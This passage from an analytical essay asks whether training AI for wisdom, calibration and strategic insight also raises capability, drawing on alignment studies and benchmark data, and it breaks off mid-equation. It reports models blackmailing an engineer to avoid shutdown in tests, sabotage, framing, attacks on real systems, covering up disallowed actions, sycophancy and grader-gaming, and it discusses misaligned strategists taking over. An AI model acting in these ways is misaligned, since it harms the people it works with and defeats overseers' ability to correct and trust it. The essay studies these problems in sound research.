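Imitation should limit spillover into capability, since the model is trained to match a particular person's judgment rather than to find the best possible answer. But Leong grants that sufficiently accurate imitation may require advances in the state of the art. Leong also suggests amplifying the imitations through debate, or by repeatedly training a model to reproduce what many copies achieve together. These techniques are general, and there is no obvious reason they would work for wise advice but not for programming.

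### Better self-checking helps with everything

A system that catches its own mistakes will catch them in code as well as in advice. In the essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, the author expects better metacognition to make AI systems less inclined to agree with their users and more consistent in their conduct, but also to make them more capable and bring self-improving AI closer. The author suspects that weak metacognition is a major part of why language models seem brilliant in some settings and incompetent in others. If so, *c* could be very large, because work on metacognition would remove one of the main limits on capability.

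Several studies that the essay summarises suggest that training for wiser judgment also improves capability. Double-Checker, a 2025 project, worked with reasoning models that kept repeating the same error when they reviewed their own work. A modest amount of training on critiques, combined with rounds of revision, greatly improved their results on difficult mathematics benchmarks. Meta-R1, also from 2025, adds a separate process that plans the model's reasoning, monitors it and controls when it stops. This made the model more efficient and sometimes more accurate.

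A third 2025 study, by Zhang and colleagues, bears more directly on calibration. The team trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether its answer was likely to be correct. An external controller could then use those estimates to cut computation without losing accuracy. A test of accuracy alone would not detect this spillover from calibration to efficiency.

These studies measured mathematical performance, accuracy and cost. They are good evidence that some metacognitive improvements raise capability, but they don't show whether the systems would make fewer large-scale errors, so they give a value for *c* but not for *w*.

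The gains aren't automatic either, and an attempt to improve a model's judgment can make it less capable. In another study the essay describes, Kargupta and colleagues compared reasoning by people and by 18 models on the same problems. When they prompted models to use the kinds of thinking that had helped most on a task, performance improved substantially in some cases but got worse almost as often.

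A commenter on the essay suggests that better metacognition could sharply reduce errors in programming, where developers can easily reward correct work, but barely improve conversation, where training still rewards pleasing the user. This may be the worst combination, a large spillover into capability with almost no direct gain in judgment. The essay's author agrees this might happen but thinks much of metacognition is general enough to help with questions such as how hard it is to make AI safe.

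The distinction Johnson and colleagues draw between two kinds of metacognition could help here. One kind, such as monitoring one's memory or checking one's reasoning, improves performance on well-structured tasks with clear standards of accuracy. The other, which they call *perspectival* metacognition, is for problems where people have several partly incompatible points of view and there is no answer key to settle which is right. Training a system in self-checking should raise its benchmark scores almost automatically, but training it to recognise that a hospital's managers, doctors and patients want different things might raise them much less.

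But even perspectival metacognition probably has some spillover into capability. Johnson and colleagues expect it to make AI more robust, meaning more consistent on similar inputs, less biased and better in unfamiliar situations, all of which customers would pay for. One training method they suggest is to reward a model only when it chooses both the right metacognitive strategy and the right answer, but they report no experiment testing its effect on wisdom or capability.

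The essay's author sees the key uncertainty as whether metacognitive improvements can outpace the capability gains they enable, which is close to asking whether *w* exceeds *c*(*r* − *d*). The author leans towards thinking the net effect is good but says it is impossible to know, and warns that better metacognition would just make a badly aligned system more competently misaligned.

### Training a model to give good advice

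Some of the most detailed experiments on training for judgment address a narrow part of it, whether a model will do something plainly wrong to achieve its goal. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether the improvement carried over to other situations.

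They first trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on about 10,000 examples of an AI in a similar dilemma that didn't misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, with about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), reduced it to about 1%.

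The best training data looked quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. In one, a user responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The AI declines to name a number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are minor and easy to reverse.

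This advice is close to what Cotton-Barratt means by wisdom, because it goes beyond the requested number to address the error that the number might cause. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The resulting model also had the best overall score of the models compared on a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

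By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate audits. They consider this risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the cause.

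The team also tried training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should think and act, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the material wasn't aimed at blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

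Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct and knowledge of the constitution. They don't discuss any general-capability scores from before and after training, so their experiments don't show how the training affected general capability.

Two details suggest that the effect on capability was small. First, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing a name in a prompt presumably doesn't make a model much more or less intelligent, so this kind of conduct can vary a lot while capability stays roughly the same. Second, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice it was trained on, with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The model could already give such advice when prompted, and training made it more likely to act accordingly. In Carlsmith's terms, the training mostly changed disposition, and there is less reason to expect that to spill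 over into capability than teaching a new skill would.

That inference is still weaker evidence than a benchmark score. Even if the model gained no capability, the method used to train it may help improve capability elsewhere. The most important step in producing the advice was having the model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%. Someone could try the same procedure with a written standard for good research or good business strategy, which are also hard to score automatically.

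### How far the training carries

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the same training can generalise in different ways. The researchers gave models documents about a specification of how they should behave, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents described, so the examples alone don't determine what a model learns.

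Anthropic researchers remain cautious about how reliable these methods are. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The update, from the team that studies models' internal workings, also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues had applied their methods to every released Claude model since Opus 4.5. The incidents show that success on the tests was not enough to prevent such behavior, but not that the methods failed, since the models might have behaved worse without them.

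Poor generalisation makes the break-even condition harder to meet. In the narrow project above, the spillover of 3 added 1.2 points to the shortfall, and the direct gain was 2. If less than 60% of that gain carries over from the test to the decisions that matter, the project increases the shortfall. The spillover doesn't necessarily shrink along with the gain, because a model might learn to recite good principles in one type of scenario but use its improved reasoning everywhere.

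Reading a model's explanations may also become a less reliable way to check what it has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what *Claude* believes than when asked what *they* believe. So a model can learn to describe a wise character without fully adopting that character's views.

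### No loss is not the same as no gain

One set of experiments did take general capability into account. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and also worked on a benchmark the AI systems had not optimised for. According to Anthropic, the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them.

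Avoiding sycophancy is clearly relevant to wise advice. A hospital's managers, for example, need an adviser that will tell them when their plan is bad. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, is less relevant. So the ten failures are at best a partial measure of wisdom.

Anthropic announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while Chen and colleagues more cautiously describe them as "largely preserving general capability". Preserving capability was part of the task, so the result shows that automated researchers can find methods that do this. It doesn't show that a typical method for improving judgment would preserve capability.

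Both phrases also address developers' usual worry that safety training will make a model less useful, which they test by checking that its scores haven't fallen. Critics who see wisdom research as disguised capabilities work are worried that the scores will rise. A model that improved by several points on every benchmark would have suffered no degradation, but it could still fail the break-even condition.

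To test for that, researchers could take several copies of one model, train half on wise advice and the other half on the same amount of equally well-written material about something else, and then give all of them general benchmarks and judgment problems unlike any in the training. The difference between the two groups' scores would estimate what the wisdom training added beyond the effect of extra training on good text. Each group would need several copies because, as the BERT experiments showed, identical training can produce quite different models by chance, and a lucky run could easily be mistaken for spillover.

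## What comparisons across models show, and why calibration comes apart

Few teams have run experiments with matched copies of a model. Most of the evidence on how judgment relates to capability comes from testing whether the more capable of the models already released also judge better. The answer varies widely from trait to trait, and for calibration it also depends on which of two standard formulas a researcher uses.

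### From a table of scores to a correlation

*Safetywashing* is named for the worry that companies will present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. It covers models from 2024 and earlier, so its results are a historical baseline, but its method still works on newer models.

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores that had a row for each of 26 chat models (models trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation) and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. The benchmarks covered things like school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not outweigh those with tightly bunched scores.

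Next they looked for the weighted sum of the twelve columns that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *v*₁ to *v*₁₂ are the weights,

capability score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*₁₂*z*₁₂

The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variation. For the chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have captured only about a twelfth in a large sample. Llama-3 70B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

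Finally, they ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the safety and capability scores. As a check, they also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it. They then repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as assistants.

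Among chat models, the average correlation between pairs of the capability benchmarks was 0.675. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with general capability is about as closely tied to it as one capability test is to another.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

In these selected results for chat models, a positive correlation means more capable models did better on the trait, and a negative one means they did worse.

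| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.787 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safety training | −0.314 |
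| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.668 |

The correlation for ETHICS is slightly higher than the one between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT. For these models, a test of everyday moral knowledge worked almost like another test of general capability. If that still holds, this part of wisdom improves by default as models become more capable, though the correlation can't show whether it improves fast enough.

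Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that the pattern arises because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. More capable models would then have more moral knowledge without tending to behave better. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between capacity and disposition.

They describe the correlations for the two behavioural tests as low. That makes sense for their purpose of checking whether a safety benchmark is really measuring capability, because a negative correlation rules this out. But sycophancy still has a lot to do with capability. Its correlation of −0.668 is almost exactly as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, only in the opposite direction, and capability accounts for about 45% of the variance in the models' sycophancy ranks (0.668 squared).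 In this sample, default wisdom on this trait not only failed to keep up with the requirement but tended to be lower in more capable models.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant may explain part of this, since human raters may reward flattery. It can't explain all of it, because the correlation among base models was −0.656.

The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker evidence of a decline. Scores on it differed little between models, so the ranking may reflect only trivial differences.

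The distinction between knowledge and behaviour also doesn't fit some of the results. TruthfulQA is meant to catch a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, yet it behaved like a test of knowledge, even among base models (0.697). This may be because Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, in which the model only has to pick the true statement from a list. A model could do that reliably and still repeat the falsehood in conversation.

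BBQ, a test of social bias, is another awkward case. Its short passages sometimes contain enough information to answer the question and sometimes don't. The correlation with capability was 0.768 when the passage settled the question and −0.373 when it didn't. The subject matter was the same, so the difference seems to come from whether the model had to use information or cope with the lack of it.

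The results for resistance to adversarial inputs are similarly mixed. More capable models were better at handling text altered to confuse them (0.655 on the AdvGLUE benchmark) but somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. Researchers had made much the same arguments for treating both kinds of resistance as distinct from capability.

Ren and colleagues therefore warn readers not to trust even their own distinction without measurements, writing that intuitive distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon or taken seriously". The warning also applies to the components of wisdom. Foreseeing delayed consequences sounds like knowledge, and sticking to a sound decision under pressure sounds like a tendency, but we can't tell from those descriptions how either relates to capability.

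### Two ways to score confidence

Calibration gives the clearest example of how much a correlation depends on the choice of measure. Ren and colleagues scored it in two common ways, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam. They took a model's confidence to be the probability it assigned to the option it chose. With the Brier score, calibration had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. With root-mean-square calibration error, the correlation was 0.201. (For both measures they reversed the scale, so that a positive correlation means more accurate models were better calibrated.)

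The gap was just as wide for systems that recognise objects in photographs, where the correlation was 0.985 for the Brier score and 0.152 for calibration error. Calibration can therefore look nearly the same as accuracy or almost unrelated to it, depending on which measure is used.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. Let *c* be the confidence a model states in an answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

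Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better. Now group the answers by stated confidence, and let *p* be the share of a group that is right. Within the group, *y* averages *p*. The average squared distance from *c* to *y* is therefore the squared distance from *c* to *p*, plus the variance of *y* around *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for something that is either right or wrong. Averaging over all the groups gives

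Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The left-hand average is the calibration term, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Its square root is the root-mean-square calibration error. The right-hand average, the refinement term, does not contain *c*. It shrinks as *p* gets close to 0 or 1, so a model that is nearly always right has a small refinement term even if it is badly calibrated.

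The table applies this to three made-up models that each state the same confidence in every answer.

| Share of answers right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better (0.0981 against 0.24, where lower is better) because it gets more answers right. Correcting its confidence to 90% would improve the score by only 0.0081.

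The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of adjusting a single model's confidence, because the model's accuracy stays the same and any change in the score comes from the confidence. It is misleading for comparing models that differ in accuracy.

If calibration error is the right measure, calibration is about as separate from capability as anything measured in *Safetywashing*. A correlation of 0.201 means accuracy accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the models' calibration ranks. Among base models, the correlation was 0.025, which is practically zero.

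It should also be possible to improve calibration without changing capability. If a model is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, someone who knew this could relabel the 99% as 90% and leave every answer as it was. Calibration would improve, and benchmark scores would stay the same. More ambitious methods may affect capability too, since some of the training experiments on self-checking also made models more efficient.

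On average, chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher than base models. So training models to be helpful assistants seems to have made them worse at judging their own reliability. Calibration evidently responds to training, although in this case nobody was trying to change it.

These 2024 results are for multiple-choice questions, where researchers can read a model's confidence directly from its probabilities. When a current model writes "I'm fairly sure" in a long answer, that stated confidence may be better or worse calibrated than its probabilities. Relabelling also requires a record of how often the model has been right on similar questions, which is easy to collect for exam questions and much harder for long-range judgment.

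### Calibrated but unhelpful

Good calibration is also less valuable on its own than it sounds. Suppose a hospital's managers ask an adviser a hundred yes-or-no questions about the effects of their new rules, and it gets sixty right. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the managers can't tell which forty answers are wrong.

A second adviser is also right about 60% of the time, but it states 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right nine times in ten and three times in ten respectively. (Suppose the questions have several options, since on a yes-or-no question it should switch any answer it gives only 30%.) It is as accurate and as well calibrated as the adviser that always states 60%, but the managers know which half of its answers to check. Its refinement term is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15,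 compared with 0.24 for the first adviser.

The refinement term includes the ability to tell strong answers from weak ones, which matters for wise judgment but isn't captured by calibration error. Calibration is the part of self-knowledge that is easiest to separate from capability, and it can be fixed by simply relabelling confidence levels. Telling good answers from bad ones takes some understanding of the subject, so it may well depend much more on capability. The correlation of 0.955 can't show whether it does, because the Brier score mixes that ability with plain accuracy.

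### Guessing and declining in 2026

The most extensive public figures for current models concern a related skill, admitting ignorance. In 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that tests which reward right answers but don't penalise wrong ones give models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

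The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

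Carbon and Opus 5.5 are a good pair for testing statistical separability. They scored 60 and 59 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, but Opus 5.5 guessed more than four times as often when it didn't have the right answer. The index depends slightly on the guessing rate, because 5% of it is a reward for not guessing, as the machine-learning writer Raschka explains. That reward added about 4.5 points to Carbon's score and about 2.5 to Opus 5.5's. Without it, Opus 5.5 would have been about one point ahead instead of one point behind, so the two would still be roughly equal.

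Another pair of models shows that "equally capable" depends on the measure used. In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the version of the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By October, Argon's guessing rate was 4% and GPT-6 Astra's was 50%. But the firm revised the index that month, and the new version puts GPT-6 Astra several points ahead.

The rate also rises and falls from one release to the next while capability goes up. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The more capable GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate dropped by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. Google's rate later rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for the stronger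 Carbon. A trait that simply followed capability would not change direction like this. The obvious explanation is that developers' choices matter a great deal, although each release changed many things at once.

The rate can vary even within a single model. Carbon's was 11% at its high reasoning setting and only 4% at medium. Perhaps longer reasoning produces more candidate answers, and the model then accepts some of them without good reason.

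### What the guessing rate leaves out

A model doesn't need any competence to get a low guessing rate, because it would score 0% by declining every question. In a September snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The rate can also be a poor guide to how many wrong answers a user will see, because it excludes the questions the model gets right. The next table shows roughly what happens to 100 questions, based on the firm's published accuracy figures, guessing rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones). Rounding could shift the entries by about a point.

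| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, guesses more often than Opus 5.5 when it lacks the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it lacks the answer less often. It also has the best net score, 67 against 54 for Carbon.

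But in the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Suppose instead that a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 then scores 79 − 12*k* and Carbon scores 58 − 5*k*, so Carbon is better when *k* is above 3. A trivia player should consult Fable 5.2, but a pharmacist checking doses with no chance to look anything up should probably prefer Carbon. If wisdom means avoiding large-scale errors, *k* is large in the cases that matter most.

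The same reasoning shows when a model ought to decline. If it has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average and declining is worth 0. It should answer only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 90% when *k* is 9. A model needs good calibration to apply this rule, because it has to estimate its own *p* accurately. It also needs a sensible value for *k*, which requires judging consequences rather than its own reliability. A model that declines some questions will miss some it would have answered correctly, which may partly explain why Carbon's accuracy is lower than Opus 5.5's.

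A model can therefore do well on calibration and badly on abstaining, or the reverse. A model that attempts every question and gives an accurate probability for each answer, so that the answers it marks as 20% likely are right one time in five, is perfectly calibrated but has a guessing rate of 100%. Another model might decline 50 questions out of 100 and claim complete certainty about the rest, getting 45 right and 5 wrong. Its guessing rate is only 9% (5 wrong answers out of the 55 questions it didn't get right), but it is overconfident in every answer it gives.

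Calling wrong answers "guessing" also involves an assumption about what is going on inside the model. The published rate can't distinguish a model that answered despite low confidence from one that was confident but wrong. The remedy for the first would be to change how it responds when its confidence is low, and for the second to improve its calibration or its knowledge.

Other figures called "hallucination rates" don't necessarily measure the same thing either. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2% (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. Someone who compared OpenAI's 2% with Google's 4% on AA-Omniscience would rank the two models in the wrong order.

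Admitting ignorance about facts is only a modest part of wisdom, and none of these questions is about whether a goal is worth pursuing. Late in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. According to Mowshowitz, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is too inclined towards whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, Astra is a current example of capability without much wisdom. The guessing rate would be a poor way to detect the problem, since Fable 5.2's is almost as high.

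### How much a few dozen models can show

A correlation across a handful of models can be due to chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety scores for AI agents. Across seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one score tended to do badly on the other. When they extended the comparison to eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02.

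They then drew random sets of seven from the eighteen. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, although the full group had almost none. In the same audit, one safety score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a capability benchmark, across the first nine models but only 0.16 across twenty. A researcher who had stopped at nine would have concluded that this trait came with capability.

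*Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is better but still few. If those models were independent, the usual rough 95% ranges would be as follows.

| Trait | Reported correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.822 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Calibration error | 0.201 | −0.20 to 0.55 |
| MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 | −0.74 to −0.14 |
| Sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.84 to −0.38 |

The contrast between moral knowledge and sycophancy is much too large to be an accident of this sort. The figure for calibration error is less certain, since it is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one in which more capable models are noticeably better calibrated. The low figures for base models and image recognition make a strong relationship less likely.

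The models are not independent, however, so the true ranges are wider. The sample includes Llama-3 models of two sizes and two models from the French company Mistral. Models from one developer share much of their training data and many of their training methods, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, leaving out all the models from one developer changed the correlation from +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

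The correlation with capability also depends on how much capability varies across the sample. In a primary school, taller children read better because they are older, but within a single class height barely predicts reading. The sample in *Safetywashing* is like the whole school, ranging from a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to models more than a hundred times that size. The leading models of late 2026 are more like one class, so the correlation between moral knowledge and capability could be weak among them even if moral knowledge still rises with capability overall. Comparing two closely matched models, such as Carbon and Opus 5.5, avoids this problem, but it is a sample of two.

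Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases that a model passed or failed, typically without a margin of error. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms. Ignoring severity is a particular problem for measuring wisdom, which concerns *large-scale* errors. A benchmark that only counts failures gives a model the same score for a hundred trivial mistakes as for ninety-nine trivial mistakes and one catastrophic one.

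Finally, none of these comparisons is an experiment. Sycophancy rose with capability in the 2024 sample, yet automated researchers have since found training methods that reduce it without much effect on capability. Google's models guess far less than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI could get the same result by changing one part of its training. The companies use different data, rewards and rules for when a model should answer, and any of these could explain the gap. The fall from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models suggests that the company can change the rate a lot, but a controlled change to one model would be needed to show how, and what else changes as a result.

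## Whether strategic insight can be raised separately

A model that reports its uncertainty accurately, including when it has no answer, is useful to someone who already knows what to ask, but much of strategic competence is working out what to ask.

Suppose a coastal town plans to raise its sea wall by half a metre, and the council asks an adviser a hundred questions about the plan, such as whether the contractor will finish by October and whether the government will pay half the cost. The adviser's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and most are close to 0 or 100%, so the council can act on them. The wall is finished on time and on budget, but two years later the town is flooded by the river behind it, which the council hadn't asked about.

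None of the adviser's answers was wrong, and an adviser who knew every answer for certain would have done no better. A good strategist would have asked where else water could come from. A very good one might have noticed that the council had framed the problem badly. The council was trying to keep all the water out, when it could have moved the hospital and the power station uphill and let a few streets flood.

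Strategy also means giving enough weight to rare disasters. Suppose a storm surge has a 1% chance of topping the new wall each year. An adviser who tells the council every autumn that the town is 99% likely to stay dry is perfectly calibrated. But the chance of at least one surge topping the wall in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and a council that hears "99%" every year may never prepare for it.

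### Wei Dai's proposal

In February 2026 Wei Dai proposed deliberately raising AI systems' strategic competence. In Dai's view, a system with enough strategic competence might realise that recursive self-improvement, the accelerating loop behind an intelligence explosion, is too dangerous to start because the system is not yet good enough at philosophy, strategy or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It could then explain this to people and help them arrange a pause.

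Dai would rather have AI systems work with people towards a global pause, partly through argument and advice, than have them refuse to do research that makes AI more capable, as others had suggested. If one company's models refused, they would stop that company at most, and the company could probably retrain them.

The proposal is for people who are fairly confident that near-human-level systems will be aligned but worry about later problems, such as aligning a superintelligence or answering the philosophical questions that arise along the way. Dai had previously focused on making AI systems better philosophers, but came to think this might be too hard.

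High-level strategy lacks feedback, as philosophy does, but Dai still expects it to be easier than philosophy, for two reasons. One is that the target is clearer. Philosophers disagree about what good philosophy is, but councillors with very different views can agree that a flooded hospital is a failure.

The other reason is that some of the skills useful in high-level strategy are also useful in lower-level strategy, where developers can train them more easily. Developers can check within days whether a planned delivery arrived. A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and a decision about whether to pause AI might never be clearly shown to be right or wrong.

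AI is already improving fast where feedback is good. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards over a long series of fights. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

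### Why continuity cuts both ways

Training a model on games and business plans improves its high-level strategy only if the skill carries over. If little of it does, the model could become very good at Slay the Spire and still give no useful advice about a pause in AI development. If much of it does, it will presumably also carry over to commercial negotiation, military planning and running a research laboratory. The same transfer that makes the training useful for high-level strategy would then also produce a large gain in capability.

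A project could focus on the strategic skills that the games don't test. Slay the Spire has a fixed goal, and a player who loses can start again. Training a system to question whether a goal is worth pursuing, or to avoid irreversible moves, would probably do little for its win rate. These parts of strategy look the most separable, but they also get the least feedback, so a developer who targets them loses much of the advantage that strategy was supposed to have over philosophy.

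Ben Goldhaber, who writes about AI advisers, replied to Dai that strategic competence will "largely track general model capabilities". If so, and if it rises fast enough, deliberate work on it is redundant. Another commenter thought that strategy fits the direction developers are already pushing in. A third thought that a model could advise slowing down without any special strategic skill, by noticing that experts disagree sharply about the danger.

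None of them offered measurements. Another commenter raised a more awkward problem with Dai's plan, which is that plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack a way to get everybody to stop. If that is right, an AI that reached the same conclusion would add one more voice to a group that has so far been unable to coordinate.

### Advisers that people can trust together

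In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that ways to validate and audit advice, and institutions that people trust to do so, won't come with general capability and need deliberate work. According to Goldhaber, AI advisers would warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it really was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around the warning, if three conditions hold. The first is that people turn to AI advisers and trust them. The second is that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods and avoid deceiving themselves. The third is that the advisers share enough of a foundation that different advisers and different people can trust one another's reasoning.

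Two governments racing to build more powerful AI might each be willing to pause but suspect that the other doesn't see the danger. If both consult advisers whose reasoning the other side can check, each learns that its rival has heard the same warning. That is enough to secure a pause if pausing together is the best outcome for both. But if each would do better by racing while the other paused, the pause will collapse even if they understand each other perfectly. They would then need inspections, and Goldhaber expects advisers to recommend institutions and hardware for verifying an agreement.

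A shared foundation also raises the risk of shared errors. Suppose five advisers each have a 10% chance of getting a big question wrong. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together about once in 100,000 times. If they all reason from the same flawed foundation, all five could be wrong together nearly once in ten times, and their agreement would look just as reassuring.

Goldhaber lists several other reasons for doubt. Advisers might reinforce what each user already believes. AI companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and many groups will say that their AI is truthful, whether or not it is. Building trustworthy advisers might also take much longer than building smarter ones, in which case capability would still advance faster than wisdom.

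Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy, because people would have no reason to trust advice fixed in advance. This is a difficulty for Dai's plan, since Dai hopes for a particular conclusion. If developers kept adjusting a model until it recommended a pause, its recommendation would reflect their views and would not be evidence about the danger. They would have to train it on other strategic questions and accept whatever it concluded about pausing.

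### When the strategist is misaligned

The main risk, which Dai points out, is that better strategy could help near-human-level systems take over if they are not aligned. In another discussion, Dai called strategic competence even more double-edged than philosophical competence.

How much this matters depends on how likely the systems are to be aligned. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that better strategy lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if they are aligned and raises it by 20 points if they aren't. If *q* is the probability that they are aligned, the training helps on balance only when

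4*q* > 20(1 − *q*)

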